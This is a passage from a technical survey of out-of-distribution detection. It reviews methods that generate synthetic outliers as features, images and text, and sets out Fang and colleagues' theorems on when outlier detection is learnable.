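They also found that detection got worse when the noise was very large, and suggest that this was because the outliers overlapped with ID data. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, however, outliers made with such large noise would rarely land among the ID features. It seems more likely that they became too easy to recognise.

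Performance also depends on when training starts to use the outliers. NPOS had an FPR95 of 9.4% when training used them from the start, 5.8% when it added them halfway through, and 32.7% when it added them only at the very end. The boundary of the ID data moves as the features change, so an outlier at a suitable distance early in training may be too near or too far later.

### Do they represent real outliers?

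He et al. objected in 2022 that some generated outliers do not represent real ones. A person can at least inspect generated images and text for this problem, but synthetic features, including those that GROD generates, are hard to check directly because a feature vector may not correspond to any possible input.

Some synthetic outliers are clearly unrepresentative. *OVOR* (2024), which uses NPOS in a system that learns new classes over time, notes that NPOS can produce outliers that lie within the training data. OVOR's training loss gives less weight to extreme errors, which limits the damage from these false outliers.

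Results on individual test sets also support the objection. On CIFAR-100, the softmax baseline accepted 85.3% of house numbers and 73.4% of scenes as in-distribution. With NPOS, the detector accepted only 18.0% of house numbers but 80.4% of scenes, while with VOS it accepted 30.0% of scenes. The NPOS outliers therefore helped the network reject some real outliers but not others. On the industrial products, training with VOS outliers gave much worse results than training with none.

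Synthetic outliers can be useful without closely resembling real ones, as long as training on them puts the detector's boundary in the right place. On the PASCAL VOC detector, Du and colleagues reached an AUROC of 88.7% with VOS, close to the 90.2% they measured with real outliers from another photograph collection. Li and Zhang found that the average angle between the features of real outliers and the nearest class prototype was 59 degrees with CIDER and 79 degrees with HamOS. Training on synthetic outliers, as HamOS does, was therefore associated with greater separation between real outliers and the class prototypes.

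Podolskiy and colleagues' tests of RoBERTa also lend some support to GCOS's use of low-variance directions. But Li, Lu and colleagues found that the most useful directions differ between outlier sets, so synthetic outliers along a few directions can miss many real ones.

Placing synthetic outliers around the ID clusters cannot help much when the features of real outliers fall inside those clusters, as they did for most dogs in the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. A synthetic outlier near the edge of the cat cluster would not separate cats from dogs, and one inside the cluster would train the detector to reject cats. Synthetic feature vectors also do not show the network how the two animals differ.

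## Outliers generated as images and text

Methods such as VOS and NPOS insert synthetic feature vectors just before a network's final layer, so the loss on these outliers doesn't train the layers that compute the features. A generated image or text passes through the whole network, so every layer can learn from it. If a network gives cats and dogs the same features, images of dog-like animals could train it to tell them apart. People can also inspect generated images and text directly.

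One drawback of generating outliers as images is the computation required. In *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), computing outlier features for 100 classes took about six minutes, but turning them into 100,000 images took 7.5 hours, and training on those images took another 8.5 hours. The features took up 7 megabytes and the images almost 12 gigabytes.

Synthetic outlier images can also contain in-distribution objects by accident. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, used the image generator Stable Diffusion to replace cars in street photographs with unusual objects. It generated another car in 1,307 of 9,952 cases. Training on such an image as an outlier teaches the detector to reject cars.

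### From a feature vector to an image

*Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced Dream-OOD, an early method for generating realistic, high-resolution outliers. It uses Stable Diffusion, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step, guided by vectors computed from a text prompt. An outlier just outside a known class is hard to describe in words, so Dream-OOD puts a feature vector into the prompt instead.

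Dream-OOD trains an image network whose features line up with the vectors that a text-to-image generator uses for the class names. It then picks isolated training features and adds noise to them, as NPOS does. Each resulting vector replaces the class name in a prompt for a photograph of that class, and the generator draws the image. Dream-OOD then trains a classifier on these images with the same kind of energy-based loss as VOS.

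On ImageNet-100, Dream-OOD had an average FPR95 of 38.8%, compared with 44.0% for NPOS and 49.0% for VOS. (FPR95 values treat ID inputs as the positive class unless noted.) ReAct, a post-processor that caps unusually large feature values, had a lower rate than NPOS and VOS, at 41.2%, without using synthetic outliers. On textures, however, Dream-OOD accepted 54.0% of outliers, compared with 9.0% for NPOS.

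### BOOD: pushing features across a boundary

Liao and colleagues point out that an isolated feature is not necessarily close to a boundary between classes. BOOD uses the same kind of feature space and generator as Dream-OOD but chooses its outliers differently:

1. Take the feature $z$ of each training image and its correct class $y$.
2. Move the feature in small steps that raise the classification loss $\ell$, and count the steps until the predicted class changes. Each step is

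$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_z\, \ell(f(z), y)\big), \qquad \alpha = 0.015$$

3. Keep the 5% of features that need the fewest steps.
4. Push each of these across the boundary and then a few steps further.
5. Put the result into the prompt in place of the class name and generate an image, for a total of 1,000 images per class.

Suppose a feature consists of two numbers, and the classifier predicts class A if the first is larger and class B otherwise. One step moves a class A feature from (0.53, 0.51) across the boundary to (0.515, 0.525). Two more steps take it to (0.485, 0.555). A feature at (0.80, 0.21) would need 20 steps to cross, so BOOD would not select it.

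The boundary here separates two known classes, so a feature that goes too far can end up among the examples of class B. Liao and colleagues tried between zero and five extra steps and found two worked best. With more steps, some images gradually turned into examples of other classes.

They trained a convolutional network on the images and reported these average FPR95 values:

| ID data | VOS | NPOS | Dream-OOD | BOOD |
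|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 74.0% | 46.7% | 40.3% | 10.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | 49.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 35.4% |

BOOD's gain over Dream-OOD was 30 points on CIFAR-100 but only three on ImageNet-100. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was one point lower than with ordinary training. The test outliers for CIFAR-100 were house numbers, textures and scenes, so the results don't show whether BOOD helps with near outliers.

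Liao and colleagues also generated images from the selected features without pushing those features across the boundary. FPR95 rose to 99.6% and AUROC fell to 7.8%, so the detector usually scored real outliers as more ID-like than ID images. Presumably the generated images still showed the known classes, so the detector learned to reject those classes.

The images from unpushed features were useless as outliers even though they came from the same generator, so BOOD's success can't be explained just by the detector learning to tell generated images from photographs.

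Selecting features near the boundary also mattered. When Liao and colleagues instead pushed randomly chosen features across it, FPR95 was 44.3%. The reason is less clear, because these features also end up just past a boundary. They may move so far to get there that the generated images no longer resemble the known classes.

### Editing photographs

*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SynOOD, which creates outliers by altering real photographs. A model that can describe images first lists everything in a photograph except the main subject. For a photograph of a panda, the list might include bamboo, leaves and a railing. Stable Diffusion then partly redraws the photograph with this list as its prompt, so the surroundings gradually replace the panda. SynOOD repeats this three times, each time using the gradient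 of an ordinary classifier's energy score to adjust Stable Diffusion's starting noise.

The detector is a CLIP vision transformer, which compares an image with the names of the known classes $\mathcal{Y}$ and with about 11,000 other words $\mathcal{Y}^-$, called negative labels. Its score is the share of total similarity that goes to the known classes:

$$S(x) = \frac{\text{sim}(x, \mathcal{Y})}{\text{sim}(x, \mathcal{Y}) + \text{sim}(x, \mathcal{Y}^-)}$$

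SynOOD matches each synthetic image to a negative label. It trains a small layer on top of the image encoder to bring the two closer together, and separately adjusts the vectors of about half the negative labels.

With ImageNet as the ID data, SynOOD had an average FPR95 of 14.3%. Li and colleagues emphasise the 11-point improvement over NegLabel, the method SynOOD builds on, but the best earlier method in their comparison, CSP, had 17.5%. Images that Stable Diffusion generated directly from the negative labels gave an FPR95 of 21.9%, so the redrawing process accounts for a large part of the gain over NegLabel.

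SynOOD aims for outliers near the boundary, but it improved detection more for far outliers. On OpenOOD, its FPR95 was 17.1% for far outliers, compared with 25.7% for NegLabel, and 71.7% for near outliers, compared with 74.7%. An image of bamboo without the panda resembles the original photograph, but the network can't learn from it how a panda differs from another animal.

### Outliers without an external generator

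Regmi's ASCOOD method, from *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, makes outliers from the training images alone. It is partly meant to address spurious correlations, where a classifier relies on something that accompanies the class but doesn't define it. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land, so a classifier can score well by using the background. It may then apply the label "waterbird" to a photograph of water with no bird in it.

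A good outlier for this problem keeps the background but destroys the bird. ASCOOD computes the gradient $G$ of the correct class's logit with respect to every pixel and adds a large multiple of it to the image:

$$x' = x + \alpha G$$

The gradient is usually largest at the pixels that determine the class. Suppose an image has one bird pixel $a$ and one water pixel $b$, both with brightness 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the waterbird logit is $2a + 0.1b$. With $\alpha = 1$, the bird pixel changes to 2.5, far outside that range, while the water pixel changes only to 0.6. The logit rises from 1.05 to 5.06, so the network is more confident in "waterbird" even though the bird is gone. When a dataset has strong spurious correlations, ASCOOD can also set the smaller gradients to zero to keep the background unchanged.

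ASCOOD trains the network on these outliers with uniform targets, as in outlier exposure. It also standardises each feature vector, which fixes its length, so the network can't become more confident just by making the vector longer.

Regmi tested ASCOOD on convolutional networks. The table shows FPR95 with outliers as the positive class, so the values are not directly comparable to those for BOOD and SynOOD. The fine-grained outliers are aircraft and car models that were not in the classifier's training data.

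| ID data and outliers | Softmax | VOS | Outlier exposure | ASCOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, spurious | 60.4% | 57.7% | 33.3% | 11.4% |
| CelebA portraits, spurious | 56.0% | 54.7% | 100.0% | 42.6% |
| Aircraft, fine-grained | 63.8% | 57.3% | 56.8% | 47.9% |
| Cars, fine-grained | 58.2% | 63.2% | 60.3% | 40.8% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 57.5% | 53.3% | 46.8% | 29.9% |

The largest gain was on Waterbirds. For that dataset, outlier exposure used car photographs, which probably show few of the backgrounds that mislead the classifier. The fine-grained results are less decisive. On aircraft, a post-processor called GEN reached 50.8%, and ASCOOD's result had a standard deviation of 5.4 points across runs.

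Subtracting the gradient also destroys the object, but it lowers the correct class's logit, which makes the outlier easier to detect. With subtraction, FPR95 on cars was 60.2%, slightly worse than the softmax baseline. On aircraft, subtraction and addition had similar FPR95 values, though AUROC was six points higher with addition.

### Unfamiliar objects on the road

An object detector learns to treat everything outside its known classes as background, so it may draw no box around an outlier, such as a crate on the road. A detection score is useless in that case because there is no box to score.

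Ilyas and colleagues address this with SynOE-OD, which trains the detector to find outliers as an additional class. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street scene and used a list of 90, including a penguin, a sofa and a tyre. Stable Diffusion painted these into street photographs, either in place of known objects or on empty road. A second detector, Grounding DINO, which finds objects by name, then checked each result. If it found the new object, it tightened the bounding box around it. If it found the original class, SynOE-OD restored the original photograph, and if it found nothing, SynOE-OD deleted the box.

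Ilyas and colleagues report average precision (AP), which rises when a detector finds more objects and draws fewer false or badly placed boxes. A perfect detector scores 100%. On three sets of real street scenes with unexpected objects, their best transformer-based detectors scored 57.6%, 29.4% and 39.2%, compared with previous bests of 48.5%, 22.7% and 22.7%.

VOS found 2.9% of the obstacles in one test set, while SynOE-OD found 85.2% with the same training photographs. VOS trains a detector to score the boxes it has already drawn, so it doesn't help the detector find objects it hasn't drawn a box around.

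Accurate labels mattered much more than the number of outliers. Without the tightened boxes, AP on road obstacles fell from 46.9% to 1.3%. Restoring the photographs in which the generator had drawn another car raised AP for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%. Leaving the synthetic objects from 20 of the 90 classes in the images without labels lowered AP on one test set from 26.0% to 20.0%, because the detector learned to treat those objects as background. By contrast, training with a quarter of the outlier images lowered AP on road obstacles only from 48.7% to 46.4%.

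Adding the extra class slightly reduced average AP on the known classes, from 40.8% to 38.8%. The largest losses were for rare classes, such as bicycles, whose examples the generator had painted over.

### Outliers written by a language model

For text, a language model can write outliers from a prompt. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 70B for this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*. To create near outliers, they prompted it with examples of the ID data and asked for texts of a different kind. To create far outliers, they first generated a few sample texts with the model, then used these as examples for the rest. They filtered out texts that were invalid, repetitive or of unsuitable length.

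The detector was a smaller model, Llama 2 13B, with one output for each of two known classes and a third for outliers. In one task it sorted readers' comments from the Civil Comments dataset into toxic and non-toxic. In another it judged whether a chatbot's response was harmful, using one category of the BeaverTails dataset. The table compares its FPR95 with the best of four detection scores that need no outliers and with the same detector trained on real outliers from the test source:

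| ID data | Outliers | Best score without outliers | Synthetic outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Maths problems | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Civil Comments | Programming problems | 80.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Civil Comments | Film reviews | 61.9% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Civil Comments | ToxiGen statements | 83.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| BeaverTails | Maths problems | 24.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
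| BeaverTails | Programming problems | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BeaverTails | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| BeaverTails | Discrimination and hate speech | 91.7% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

Training on synthetic outliers worked perfectly for far outliers, but these are easy to recognise, since a maths problem looks nothing like a news comment. The comparison also somewhat favours the synthetic outliers, because all four scores depend on the logits. Abbas and colleagues did not test the Mahalanobis distance, which Podolskiy and colleagues found worked well for RoBERTa.

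Some texts used as near outliers may not be outliers. ToxiGen consists of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, so its texts arguably belong to the two known classes. The detector did not flag 145 of these statements, and it labelled 111 of those correctly. Accepting them may be right, as with the Yelp reviews.

The third output sometimes reduced accuracy. In the test with sexual content, drugs and weapons, accuracy on the ID data fell from 83.5% to 68.9%. Using a separate model for detection avoids this problem. On Civil Comments, it left accuracy unchanged. The separate model accepted 8.1% of film reviews and 14.5% of ToxiGen statements, which is about as good as the single detector.

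Abbas and colleagues also applied the method to a reward model, which scores chatbot answers during training. This model judged conversation well but maths and code poorly. A small classifier trained on synthetic outliers recognised the kind of text 94.8% of the time, compared with 95.2% after training on real outliers.

### What the generator had already seen

Generated outliers can contain information about the test outliers that isn't in the ID data. Stable Diffusion was trained on about five billion captioned images from the web, almost certainly including plants, textures and scenes like those in the tests of Dream-OOD and BOOD. The generator acts somewhat like a very large collection of auxiliary outliers, which VOS and NPOS don't have. A user with ordinary photographs can benefit from the same generator, but Liao and colleagues warn that BOOD may work less well on data that differ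 greatly from the generator's training images.

Good results don't require an external generator, however. In Regmi's tests on ImageNet-100, ASCOOD had an average FPR95 of 23.1%, compared with 36.0% for Dream-OOD. ASCOOD's advantage came mainly from textures, and Dream-OOD was slightly better on plants and animals. Some of ASCOOD's other results partly rely on prior knowledge, because its networks for birds, aircraft and cars were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds and vehicles.

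SynOOD also gets outside knowledge from CLIP, which was trained on web images too, and from the negative labels, which may include names of test outliers. NegLabel has both advantages, so they can't explain SynOOD's improvement over it.

Ilyas and colleagues tested for leakage through their list of objects. Twenty of the 90 classes also occurred in the test sets, so they removed those 20 and trained again. One detector's AP fell by at most 1.5 points. Another's fell from 29.2% to 25.6% on one test set, but it fell to 25.1% when they instead removed 20 classes that did not occur in the test sets. The drop therefore seems to come from less variety in the training objects. Even with the shared classes removed, the test objects were not completely new to the detectors, which had been pretrained on large collections of everyday objects.

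Leakage is most direct in the text experiments, because Abbas and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each test set. They asked for film reviews when the test outliers were film reviews, and for subtly toxic statements about minority groups when the test set was ToxiGen. For the maths problems, they also specified the test set's answer format. Llama 3 had probably also seen some of these public datasets in training. The results therefore show that a language model can replace real examples of outliers the user already expects.

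In one of their experiments, the prompt didn't match the outliers in the test. They trained a detector for Civil Comments only on synthetic texts in the style of ToxiGen and tested it on maths problems. Its FPR95 was 41 points higher than that of a detector trained on real ToxiGen statements, so it accepted at least 41% of the problems. When they added synthetic maths problems to the training data, the detector accepted almost none of the maths problems in the test. It also rejected every programming problem in the test, although it had trained on none.

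## The impossibility theorems of Fang and colleagues

Training data cannot include every outlier that might arrive. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether any learning method can guarantee good detection from ID data alone. No method can guarantee this for every distribution, so most of their theorems examine restrictions that might make a guarantee possible.

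Fang's 2022 paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS. In 2024, Fang and colleagues extended the theory to AUROC in a journal paper. Theorem 4 in the 2024 preprint is Theorem 5 in the published article, where later theorems are also numbered one or two higher.

### The formal setting

A domain consists of a distribution of labeled ID inputs, a distribution of outliers, and the share $\alpha$ of outliers in the test data. The domain space is the set of all domains that might occur. A learner can be designed for a particular domain space, but it isn't given the domain that the data come from.

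Every classifier $h$ has two error measures. Its ID risk $R^{\text{in}}(h)$ is its average loss on ID inputs, where rejecting an input counts as an error. Its outlier risk $R^{\text{out}}(h)$ is its average loss on outliers, where any answer except the outlier class $K+1$ is an error. The risk on the test data weights the two by the share of outliers:

$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

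A classifier that makes errors on 4% of ID inputs and accepts 20% of outliers has a risk of 5.6% if a tenth of the test data are outliers, and 12% if half are.

Let $A$ be a learner, meaning any rule that turns a training sample $S$ of $n$ ID examples into a classifier $A(S)$ from the hypothesis space $\mathcal{H}$. Detection is learnable if some learner satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R^{\alpha}(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R^{\alpha}(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n)$$

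for every domain in the domain space and every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, where $\epsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The same $\epsilon(n)$ has to work for all domains, so this is uniform learnability.

The definition places no limit on computing time, so a proof that detection is not learnable applies to every training method. The definition also compares the learner only with the best classifier in $\mathcal{H}$. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains only one classifier, detection is learnable in this sense even if that classifier is useless, because the learner can't do worse than the best classifier in $\mathcal{H}$.

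### Why the best risk must be a straight line

The training sample contains no information about $\alpha$, so the learner has to choose the same classifier whether outliers are rare or common. For a fixed classifier, risk is linear in $\alpha$, going from the ID risk at $\alpha = 0$ to the outlier risk at $\alpha = 1$. The learner's average risk is also linear. But the lowest risk in $\mathcal{H}$ can be nonlinear, because different classifiers may be best at different values of $\alpha$.

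Straight lines can't converge to a bent one. Learnability therefore requires what Fang and colleagues call the linear condition:

$$\inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

Some classifier must come as close as desired to both the lowest ID risk and the lowest outlier risk.

If only one pair of ID and outlier distributions can occur, the linear condition is also sufficient (Theorem 2). The learner can then return a classifier chosen in advance for that pair, without using its training data. When the condition fails, even complete knowledge of both distributions isn't enough, because $\alpha$ is still unknown.

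Fang and colleagues illustrated the condition with the energy score and training sets of 15,000 to 25,000 examples. The lowest possible risk formed a straight line that the detector could approach when there was a gap between the ID data and the outliers, but overlap put a bend in it that the detector's straight lines could not match at any sample size.

### One input from two sources

The simplest case of overlap is a single input $x$ that both distributions always produce. A classifier that accepts $x$ with the correct label has an ID risk of 0 and an outlier risk of 1, so its risk on the test data is $\alpha$. A classifier that rejects $x$ has a risk of $1-\alpha$. Each kind of risk can be zero alone, but the risk on the mixture is at least

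$$\min(\alpha,\, 1-\alpha)$$

The linear condition would require this to be zero. At $\alpha = 0.5$, it is 0.5.

The learner's training sample is $n$ identical copies of $x$ whatever the value of $\alpha$, so increasing $n$ doesn't help it decide whether to accept $x$. If the learner accepts $x$, it does as well as possible when 20% of test inputs are outliers. When 80% are outliers, its risk is 0.8, although rejecting $x$ would give 0.2. If it rejects $x$, its risk is 0.8 when 20% are outliers, although accepting $x$ would give 0.2.

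This impossibility result depends on the share of outliers, $\alpha$, being unknown. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) defines learnability for a known $\alpha$, and under that definition detection can be learnable despite overlap. In the one-input example, the learner would accept $x$ whenever $\alpha$ is below 0.5.

Theorem 4 generalizes the example. If the domain space contains every domain, detection is not learnable for any hypothesis space in which two classifiers disagree about whether to accept some input. The proof puts all ID data and all outliers on that input. A larger network would not help, because the result does not depend on the size of the hypothesis space.

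This theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible domain, including those where outliers are identical to ID inputs. It doesn't show that detectors are useless in practice. Suppose only 2% of ID inputs and 2% of outliers are the same input, and a classifier can separate the rest perfectly. A learner that makes the wrong choice on the shared input then loses at most two percentage points. Detection is still not learnable because this loss doesn't shrink with more data, but the loss might be tolerable.

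Fang and colleagues suggest that some near-outlier tasks involve overlap, and they leave the theory of near outliers open. Overlap may also arise inside a network, as it did for cats and dogs in the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. For a detector that uses only that network's features, telling dogs from cats is close to the one-input example.

### Disjoint supports are not enough

The natural remedy is to assume disjoint supports, so that no region of inputs can come from both distributions. Theorem 5 shows that detection is still not learnable under three conditions:

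- For every input, at least one classifier in the hypothesis space rejects it.
- The accept-or-reject rules in the hypothesis space have a finite VC dimension.
- There is no finite limit on how many inputs a classifier can accept.

Ordinary networks of a fixed size typically meet all three when the input space is infinite.

Suppose, for example, that each input is a number, and each classifier accepts everything on one side of a cutoff and rejects everything on the other. All ID inputs are 0. A classifier that accepts numbers below 0.5 makes no errors if all outliers are at 1, and one that accepts numbers above −0.5 makes no errors if all outliers are at −1. The training data are the same in both cases, but no classifier of this kind can accept 0 and reject both 1 and −1.

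The general proof looks for a similar gap in any hypothesis space of finite VC dimension $v$:

1. Choose more than $v+1$ inputs that a single classifier $\tilde{h}$ accepts. The hypothesis space can't produce every pattern of acceptances and rejections on so many inputs. At least one missing pattern accepts some of them and rejects others.
2. Place the ID distribution on the inputs that the missing pattern accepts, with the labels that $\tilde{h}$ gives them. The lowest possible ID risk is then zero.
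3. Take each of the remaining inputs in turn as the only outlier. Some classifier rejects it, so the lowest possible outlier risk is also zero.
4. A successful learner would have to reach both minimums in each of these domains. But the ID data are the same in all of them, so with a large enough sample, a single classifier would have to accept every ID input and reject every other input. No classifier in the hypothesis space does this.

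A finite VC dimension helps in ordinary classification but is an obstacle here, because outliers may appear on any side of the ID data and the classifiers aren't flexible enough to exclude them all. In refuting a conjecture by Fang and colleagues, Garov and Chaudhuri proved that unlimited flexibility doesn't solve the problem either.

### What a finite input space buys

The proof of Theorem 5 requires a missing pattern, so Fang and colleagues studied finite input spaces, still with disjoint supports. Theorem 8 covers detection with one known class, where the only decision is whether to accept an input. It assumes that for every input, some classifier in the hypothesis space rejects it, and that one classifier in the space accepts everything. Detection is then learnable exactly when the hypothesis space contains every accept-or-reject rule, except possibly the rule that rejects all inputs.

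This requirement is very demanding. With 1,000 possible inputs, there are $2^{1000}$ rules, or about $10^{301}$. Leaving out even one other rule makes detection unlearnable, because the ID data could occupy exactly the inputs that this rule accepts, and the outliers the rest.

Theorem 9 extends the positive part to several known classes. The classifier first decides whether to accept an input, then assigns accepted inputs to a class. Detection is learnable if the first step can use every accept-or-reject rule, again with the possible exception of the rule that rejects everything, and if the loss for rejecting an ID input is at least as large as the loss for confusing two known classes.

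With one known class, a learner can succeed by accepting every input in its training sample and rejecting all others. It never accepts an outlier, because the supports are disjoint and every input in the sample is ID. It errs only on ID inputs that are not yet in the sample.

The sample misses an input of probability $p$ with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-np}$. The expected share of ID data that the learner wrongly rejects is therefore at most

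$$\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} p(x)\,e^{-n\,p(x)} \;\le\; \frac{|\mathcal{X}|}{e\,n}$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possible inputs. The last step holds because $p\,e^{-np}$ is largest at $p = 1/n$, where it equals $1/(en)$. Fang and colleagues prove this bound in a more general form, for any division of the input space into a finite number of cells.

With 1,000 possible inputs and 1,000 samples, the bound is 36.8%. It is almost exact if all inputs are equally likely, since each then has a 36.8% chance of being absent from the sample. With 100,000 samples, the bound falls to 0.37%. Bringing it down to 5% takes about 7.4 samples per possible input.

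This is memorisation, because the learner infers nothing about one input from another. If it has trained on a photograph of a cat, it rejects a copy with one pixel changed. The space of digital images is finite, but a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, which allows about $10^{7398}$ different images. A memorising learner would reject almost every new photograph, so the bound is useless at this scale.

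A cleverer learner couldn't do much better under the same guarantee. If it accepted an input that was absent from its sample, it would accept every outlier in an allowed domain where that input is the only outlier. Disjoint supports alone give the learner no reason to treat similar inputs alike. Fang and colleagues note that if a minimum distance separates ID data from outliers, a nearest-neighbour detector can succeed even in some infinite input spaces.

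### When the possible distributions are limited

Another option is to restrict the distributions instead of the inputs. Fang and colleagues consider a domain space with a finite number of ID distributions, each of which can be paired with many different outlier distributions. They give as motivation that researchers use only a small number of datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Theorem 11 concerns bounded input spaces. It states that detection is learnable in such a domain space exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each ID distribution and any tolerance $\epsilon > 0$, the hypothesis space must contain one classifier that is

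- within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible ID risk, and
- within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible outlier risk for every outlier distribution that can occur with that ID distribution.

The linear condition requires a good compromise for one outlier distribution, whereas compatibility requires the same classifier to work for every possible outlier distribution. In the example with ID inputs at 0 and outliers at either 1 or −1, classifiers with a single cutoff are not compatible, but classifiers that accept an interval are, because the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 excludes both outliers. Single-cutoff classifiers would also be compatible if outliers could occur only at 1.

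With compatibility, the learner only has to work out which of the listed ID distributions produced its sample and return a classifier selected for that distribution. The gap between its risk and the lowest possible risk can shrink almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The theorem characterizes exactly when learning is possible, but its practical value is limited. A new user's data may not come from a distribution on the list. The condition also assumes a classifier that rejects all the permitted outliers, which is what most detection methods are designed to find.

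Theorem 12 assumes that an equal mixture of ID data and outliers has a density between $1/b$ and $b$ throughout a fixed region of the input space of finite size, for some constant $b$. Detection is then learnable if every domain has a classifier with zero risk and the hypothesis space has a finite Natarajan dimension, which extends the VC dimension to multiple classes.

For example, let inputs be numbers between 0 and 1, with $b = 2$ and ID data spread evenly from 0 to 0.5. Outliers spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 are allowed, because the mixture's density is 1 everywhere. Outliers spread evenly from 0.9 to 1 are not allowed, because the mixture's density would be 0 between 0.5 and 0.9 and 5 above 0.9.

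This restriction supplies the information missing from the training sample. Any part of the region without ID data must contain outliers, so the ID sample reveals both sides of the boundary. The assumption is strong for photographs, because the outliers a system receives are unlikely to fill all the space around its known classes.

### Fully connected networks

Theorem 14 applies the theory to fully connected networks, in which each unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the previous layer. It covers networks with an outlier class and detectors that apply a threshold to the softmax baseline, ODIN's rescaled softmax or the energy score. If the supports are disjoint and the loss meets the same condition, there is a network size that makes detection learnable if and only if the input space is finite. Once a network is large enough, detection is also learnable with the larger networks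 that contain it.

Fang and colleagues present the theorem as theoretical support for these three scores. The support seems weak, because the theorem relies on networks large enough to memorise. With one known class, Theorem 8 requires the network to represent nearly all $2^{|\mathcal{X}|}$ rules. A network with $W$ weights of 32 bits each can represent at most $2^{32W}$ functions, so it needs at least roughly $|\mathcal{X}|/32$ weights. That is 32 weights for 1,000 possible inputs, but more than $10^{7396}$ for CIFAR-10-sized images.

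The theorem also guarantees only that a successful learner exists, not that gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss is one. In the toy experiment with three clusters, most transformers accepted the outliers, even when the models were large enough to reject them.

### Learnability under AUROC

AUROC doesn't depend on the share of outliers, so the 2024 definition of learnability under AUROC needs no $\alpha$. The learner outputs a detection score whose average AUROC must approach the highest AUROC available, again at one rate for all domains.

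Overlap on a single input doesn't prevent learning under this definition. If all inliers and outliers are the same input, every score has an AUROC of 0.5, so the learner can't do worse than the best score. More generally, if only one pair of distributions can occur, the learner can return the best score for that pair. Learning can therefore fail under AUROC only if the learner is uncertain where the outliers are.

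Fang and colleagues prove the first impossibility result, Theorem 6, using two inputs, $x$ and $x'$. Half of the ID data are at each input, and all outliers are at one of the two. If the outliers are at $x$, the best score ranks $x'$ higher. ID data at $x'$ then score above every outlier and ID data at $x$ tie with them, so the AUROC is 0.75. If the outliers are at $x'$, the same score has an AUROC of 0.25. Reversing the ranking swaps the two results, and a score that treats both inputs equally has an AUROC of 0.5 in each case. The learner can't tell the cases apart, so in at least one of them its AUROC is at least 0.25 below the best possible.

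Most of the theorems about risk have a counterpart for AUROC:

| Allowed domains | Learnable under risk? | Learnable under AUROC? |
|---|---|---|
| All domains | No (Theorem 4) | No (Theorem 6) |
| Disjoint supports, finite VC dimension | No, if there is no limit on how many inputs a classifier can accept (Theorem 5) | No, if the input space is large enough (Theorem 7) |
| Disjoint supports, finite input space | With one known class, only if nearly every rule is available (Theorem 8) | Only if every domain has a perfect score (Theorem 10) |
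| Finitely many ID distributions | Only if the compatibility condition holds (Theorem 11) | No theorem |
| Limited density | Yes, if every domain has a perfect classifier (Theorem 12) | Yes, if every domain has a perfect score (Theorem 13) |
| Disjoint supports, fully connected networks | Only if the input space is finite (Theorem 14) | Only if the input space is finite (Theorem 15) |

The AUROC theorems, like those for risk, include technical conditions. Theorem 7, for example, requires that every input have a score that ranks it below all others. Detection is then not learnable if the input space has at least $(28d+14)\log(14d+7)$ inputs, where the VC dimension $d$ measures how many ways the scores can order pairs of inputs. For $d = 10$, the threshold is about 1,470 inputs.

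Theorem 11 has no AUROC counterpart because the linear condition for AUROC is weaker than the one for risk. The AUROC condition relates different outlier distributions to one another but doesn't link them to the ID distribution. Fang and colleagues conclude that an equivalent result would need a stronger condition.

### No theorem for FPR95

None of these theorems covers FPR95, which Fang and colleagues (2022) mention only as one of the measures researchers use when the share of outliers is unknown.

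The theorems do have consequences for FPR95 when perfect detection is possible. If the ID risk and the outlier risk both approach zero, so does FPR95, under either convention. A high AUROC also limits FPR95. With ID inputs as the positive class, every outlier above the threshold outranks the 5% of ID inputs below it, so if no scores tie,

$$\text{FPR95} \le \frac{1-\text{AUROC}}{0.05}$$

The same bound holds with outliers as the positive class. It limits FPR95 to at most 4% when the AUROC is 99.8%, but at an AUROC of 91% the bound exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. When the best available AUROC is well below 100%, a learner can get close to it and still have a much higher FPR95 than another detector with the same AUROC.

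The memorising learner shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose it gives a score of 1 to inputs from its sample and 0 to all others. With 1,000 equally likely ID inputs and 1,000 samples, it misses about 36.8% of the ID data. The missed inputs tie with the outliers, so its AUROC is about 82%. Its FPR95 is about 36.8% with outliers as the positive class but 100% with ID inputs as the positive class, because accepting 95% of ID inputs requires accepting every input with a score of 0, including all the outliers.

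## Assumptions under which outlier detection can be learned

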